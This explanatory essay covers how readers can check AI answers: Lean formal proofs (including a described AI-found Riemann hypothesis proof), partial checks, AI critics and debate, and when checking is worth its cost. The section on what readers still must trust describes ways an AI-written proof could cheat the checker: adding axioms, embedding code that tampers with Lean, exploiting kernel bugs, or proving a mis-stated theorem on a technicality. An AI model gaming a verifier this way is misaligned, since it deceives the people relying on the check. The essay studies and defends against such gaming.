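Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem by one of a fixed set of rules. There are so many steps that people almost always leave the checking to a computer.

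For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b. By the distributive law, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. A proof in Lean has to supply the definition and the law, and Lean checks each against the line it is meant to justify. If the writer gives the sum as 2ab, no law matches that line, and Lean rejects the proof.

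A small program in Lean, called the kernel, makes these comparisons. Good prose doesn't affect the result, and neither does the phrase "by standard arguments", which First Proof's referees kept finding at the hardest steps. The kernel rejects any proof with even one bad step, so small risks don't accumulate over a long proof that passes, as they do over a long argument in prose.

Until recently, this kind of check took too much work for most people. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

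### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. People announce proofs of it every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge explained that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

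The statement is much shorter than the proof. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, it amounts to this:

**for every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, if s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½**

The negative even numbers are known zeros of the function, and it has no finite value at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described this formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's proof.

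Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the code on the day of its release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. A separate checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Anthropic staff then posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels had accepted by 26 November.

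*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians usually take months to accept a major proof after someone announces it. They accepted this one within days, though few if any could follow the argument. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by its second draft, but still depended on thirteen intermediate claims that it didn't prove outright.

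A calculation with invented figures shows why the poor record of earlier claims mattered so little. If one announced proof in 1,000 is right, and a wrong one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all these checks, then passing them raises the odds that a proof is right from about 1:1,000 to about 1,000:1.

Claude also took part in the checking. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude had written con-leche under human supervision. But nobody has to take Claude's word for the results. A different programmer wrote nanoda, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, because Sutherland published the exported proof and Rubinstein published scripts.

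### What a reader still has to trust

In a February 2026 note on using Lean to check AI proofs, Tao wrote that a formal proof could give extremely high confidence, but warned that one written by an AI without supervision from a Lean expert could be unsatisfactory or even worthless. The proof might contain extra axioms or malicious code that tampers with Lean. The formal statement might also contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it on a technicality.

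Extra axioms are the easiest of these to detect. An AI could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, but Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names the three that should appear. One is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick a member from any non-empty collection. Most mathematicians use it freely.

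Tampering is possible because Lean files can run code while they are being compiled. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. It recommends a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then compiles the proof in isolation, exports it as plain data, checks the exported proof, and compares its theorem with the trusted statement.

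The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had based that part on the kernel's code. Agreement between lean4lean and the kernel on this point was therefore no extra evidence, like the agreement of Goldman's guru and follower.

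Con-leche was partly a response to such bugs. It comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that the set theory used in the formal proof is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this formal proof, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), so con-leche's guarantee depends partly on the program it is meant to back up. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so its creator, Breitner, made a version in another programming language. Breitner has yet to see an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

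Checking that the formal statement matches what people intend is harder, because no program can do it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false in Lean. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

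That mistake is harmless, since a sound kernel will reject any proof of a false statement. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the writer accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

A formal proof may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Xena finds that for about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

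The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already vetted its short statement. By contrast, according to Xena, the statement in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written code containing the definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups.

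The problem about two positive tests has the same weak point. If an AI's formal version included the assumption that the two tests err independently, Lean would confirm the answer of 45%. But Lean can't check whether that assumption is true, and it could be false if the laboratory used the same blood sample twice.

### How formal proof changes what the reader trusts

Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, a proof must exist but its contents hardly matter. The AI's competence and sincerity then stop mattering too. A model can submit a million faulty proofs without doing harm if the checker's kernel rejects them all. The reader relies instead on the checker, the people who vetted the statement and whoever ran the check.

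This is closer to relying on an instrument than to believing testimony. It also fits the exception Duede and Davey made for an AI's proof that can be checked by a program people understand. Someone who only reads about the Riemann hypothesis in the news still depends on testimony, but it comes from many people who checked independently and whose reputations would suffer if they were wrong.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, which is close to Easwaran's demand that it be transferable. Their objection gives little reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true, but it is a serious complaint about what the proof gives mathematicians, who want to know why the hypothesis is true.

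When an AI supplies an English explanation along with a Lean proof, a reader could easily assume that Lean has checked both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the check doesn't cover the explanation, because an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal proof still proves the theorem as stated in Lean, but a reader who learns from the written version may be learning a faulty argument for a true theorem.

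### Partial checks

Most questions have no formal statement, so a reader can usually check only part of an answer. The value of passing such a check depends on c, the share of wrong answers that it catches. If right answers always pass, then

**odds after passing = prior odds ÷ (1 − c)**

If the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1 (80%), passing a check that catches half of all errors raises them to 8 to 1 (89%). Passing a check that catches 90% of errors raises them to 40 to 1 (98%). Two checks that catch the same half of errors are no better than one.

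| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | Crashes, wrong output on the inputs tried | Errors on other inputs, a misunderstood task |
| Substitute the solution back | Slips in solving the equation | A wrong equation, further solutions |
| Test a prediction | Claims that conflict with what happens | Errors that don't affect the prediction |
| Open the cited sources | Invented or misreported sources | Faulty steps between them, sources left out |
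| Ask a qualified person | Missing steps, unstated assumptions, a misread question | Whatever that person overlooks or also believes |

Substituting an answer back into the problem often takes much less skill than finding it. In the earlier problem about a weak acid, a solver who forgot a square root got a pH of 5.7 instead of 2.9. A pH of 5.7 means a hydrogen-ion concentration of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Squaring that and dividing by the acid's concentration, 0.10, should give the dissociation constant, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but it gives about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The reader needs to know how these quantities are related but doesn't have to solve anything.

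Running a program tests it only on the inputs that someone tries. If it fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all pass 37% of the time, and 300 will all pass 5% of the time. Some failures, such as a mistake about people born on 29 February, are too rare for random testing to find, so the tester has to think of them. A program can also repeat the error in the argument it is meant to test. For example, a simulation of 100,000 patients will reproduce the 45% figure if it makes the same mistake of drawing each patient's two results independently.

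A prediction is useful when the answer and its main rival predict different things. A laboratory could check whether the two medical tests err independently by retesting 20 healthy people who have tested positive once. If the errors are independent, about two of them (10%) should test positive again. If a harmless substance in the blood causes the false positives, nearly all 20 should. A patient can't run this experiment but can ask whether the laboratory has.

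A doctor or statistician might see the problem without any experiment. Of the five checks, asking a qualified person is the only one that regularly catches what the text leaves out. It works better if the person answers the question before seeing the AI's answer, since an expert who reads a persuasive solution first may adopt its assumptions. A narrow question, such as whether both tests could be wrong for the same reason, takes less of the expert's time than a request to review everything.

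### AI critics and debates

A reader can ask a second AI, called a critic, to look for faults in an answer. This helps because confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that critics caught more bugs in programs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

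On the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also appeared. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A specialist can read the passage and judge whether the complaint is fair, so the critic's reliability matters less than if the critic had given only a verdict. It mattered even less for the bug in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction, and anyone who saw the kernel accept it knew that the kernel was at fault.

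In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help.

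Much of that gain probably came from the quotations, which gave people reliable evidence they had lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges. Debate worked better than having the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, but results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics. This may be why arguments for and against an answer gave readers only modest help with entrance-exam problems.

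*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) later tested debate beyond reading comprehension, on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People who read a debate judged the claims more accurately than people who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain reached about 15 percentage points for COVID-19 claims among people who already held mainstream views, but people who began as sceptics gained less. Debaters could point to existing evidence on these claims, so the result provides little evidence about how well debate works for long derivations.

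Both methods work only if at least one model does not share the error. If two debaters both assume the medical tests are independent, one may argue for 45% and the other for 99%. The first will correctly explain that the second has ignored how rare the disease is, and the judge will sensibly choose 45% without hearing that the tests are not independent because of the blood sample.

A critic is less useful when it shares the system's mistaken assumptions. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a critic objects to 10% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 72 right answers and four wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 95% of the time. But if 12 of the 20 errors come from an assumption the critic shares, it can catch only 80% of the other eight. It then accepts more than 13 wrong answers, and an accepted answer is right only about 84% of the time,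 hardly better than the 80% without a critic.

Models from different companies share many errors, so using another company's model as the critic may not help much. Changing the critic's task can help more. If the reader asks the critic to list every assumption the answer depends on, the list may include the assumption of independence even if the critic would not have flagged it as a problem. The reader can then ask the laboratory about it.

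### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, c the share of errors that a check catches, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. For someone who would otherwise act on the answer, the check is worthwhile if

**cost of checking < p × c × L**

Suppose an AI's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check catches half of wrong answers, and each wrong answer that goes uncaught causes a loss of 1,000. The check is then worth up to 0.10 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 50. If it also rejects 10% of right answers, and each of these false alarms causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from false alarms is 0.90 × 0.10 × 100 = 9, so the check is worth only 41.

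The same inequality gives the threshold for acting on an unchecked answer. Checking isn't worth the trouble when

**p < cost of checking ÷ (c × L)**

If the check costs 20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. But the answer must also be worth acting on, which by the earlier rule means the odds that it is right must exceed L ÷ G. For a gain G of 200, those odds must exceed 5 to 1, so p must be below about 17%. The next table compares the average results when the check costs 20 and raises no false alarms, and the user doesn't act on an answer that fails it.

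| Chance of error | Act unchecked | Check, then act if it passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 176 | 166 | Act |
| 10% | 80 | 110 | Check |
| 20% | −40 | 40 | Check |
| 30% | −160 | −30 | Do neither |

At a 20% chance of error, the answer is worth acting on only with the check. The rule p × c × L values the check at 100, which is too high here because a sensible person wouldn't have acted on the unchecked answer. Compared with doing nothing, the check is worth up to 60. Above a chance of error of about 26%, the answer isn't worth acting on even with this check, and the reader needs a better check or a better source.

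The inputs are rough guesses, and fluent wording can make p look smaller than it is. A reader should estimate p from the system's record on similar questions and c from the kind of check. Rereading an argument is a weak check for missing steps, which only 39% of readers noticed in the experiment by Park and colleagues. On the figures above, rereading is worth at most 39, while asking a specialist who would catch 90% of the errors is worth up to 90.

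Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to comment on the proof's correctness until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. But many people can share the result of one check, so it may be worth running even if it takes far more computing power than any single reader could justify.

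### When no test can settle the question

A tenant moves out after four years, and the landlord wants to charge her for a patch of carpet worn through under her desk. Under the lease, tenants pay for damage beyond fair wear and tear. An AI writes her two fluent pages concluding that the landlord can't charge her. No experiment will show whether the AI is right, and the dispute may never reach a court.

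Without the prose, the argument is that the landlord can charge only for damage beyond fair wear and tear, and a patch worn by a desk chair over four years is fair wear and tear, so the landlord can't charge for it. A proof checker could immediately confirm that the conclusion follows, but that would hardly help, since the dispute is about whether the patch counts as fair wear and tear. Still, setting the argument out this way shows the tenant which claim to spend her time checking.

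She can look some things up, such as whether the lease contains other clauses about floors and whether the law that the AI cites applies where she lives. If it cites court decisions, she can check that they exist. In 2023, this check would have stopped two lawyers from citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. She should also read what happened in each case, because a ruling about a carpet that was already 15 years old may not help her much if hers was new.

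She can also try the AI's reasoning on other cases. If it argues that any wear from everyday use is fair, the same principle would excuse a tenant who scratched a wooden floor by dragging a bed across it every night. If she thinks that tenant should pay, the principle is too broad, and she needs a narrower one that still covers the chair. Philosophers test arguments in a similar way. Someone who says that people may eat animals because animals can't reason has to explain why this doesn't apply to human infants. One good counterexample can refute a general principle, but a principle that survives several tests may still be wrong.

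In a new conversation, she can pose as the landlord and ask for the best case for charging the tenant. The second answer will probably be as persuasive as the first, so she can learn little from its tone. She should look for any fact or clause that the first answer left out, such as a requirement to put a mat under desk chairs. Someone at a tenants' advice service can tell her how such disputes usually end, a base rate that both answers may have left out.

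If the sources prove reliable and tenants in her position usually win, she has good reason to think she would probably win too, which may be enough to justify refusing to pay. The person wondering about eating meat can check the facts, the logic and the counterexamples in the same way, but no tribunal records which moral arguments turned out to be right. If an AI's argument passes all of these checks, that person has reason to take its conclusion seriously, but much less reason to be confident that it is true.
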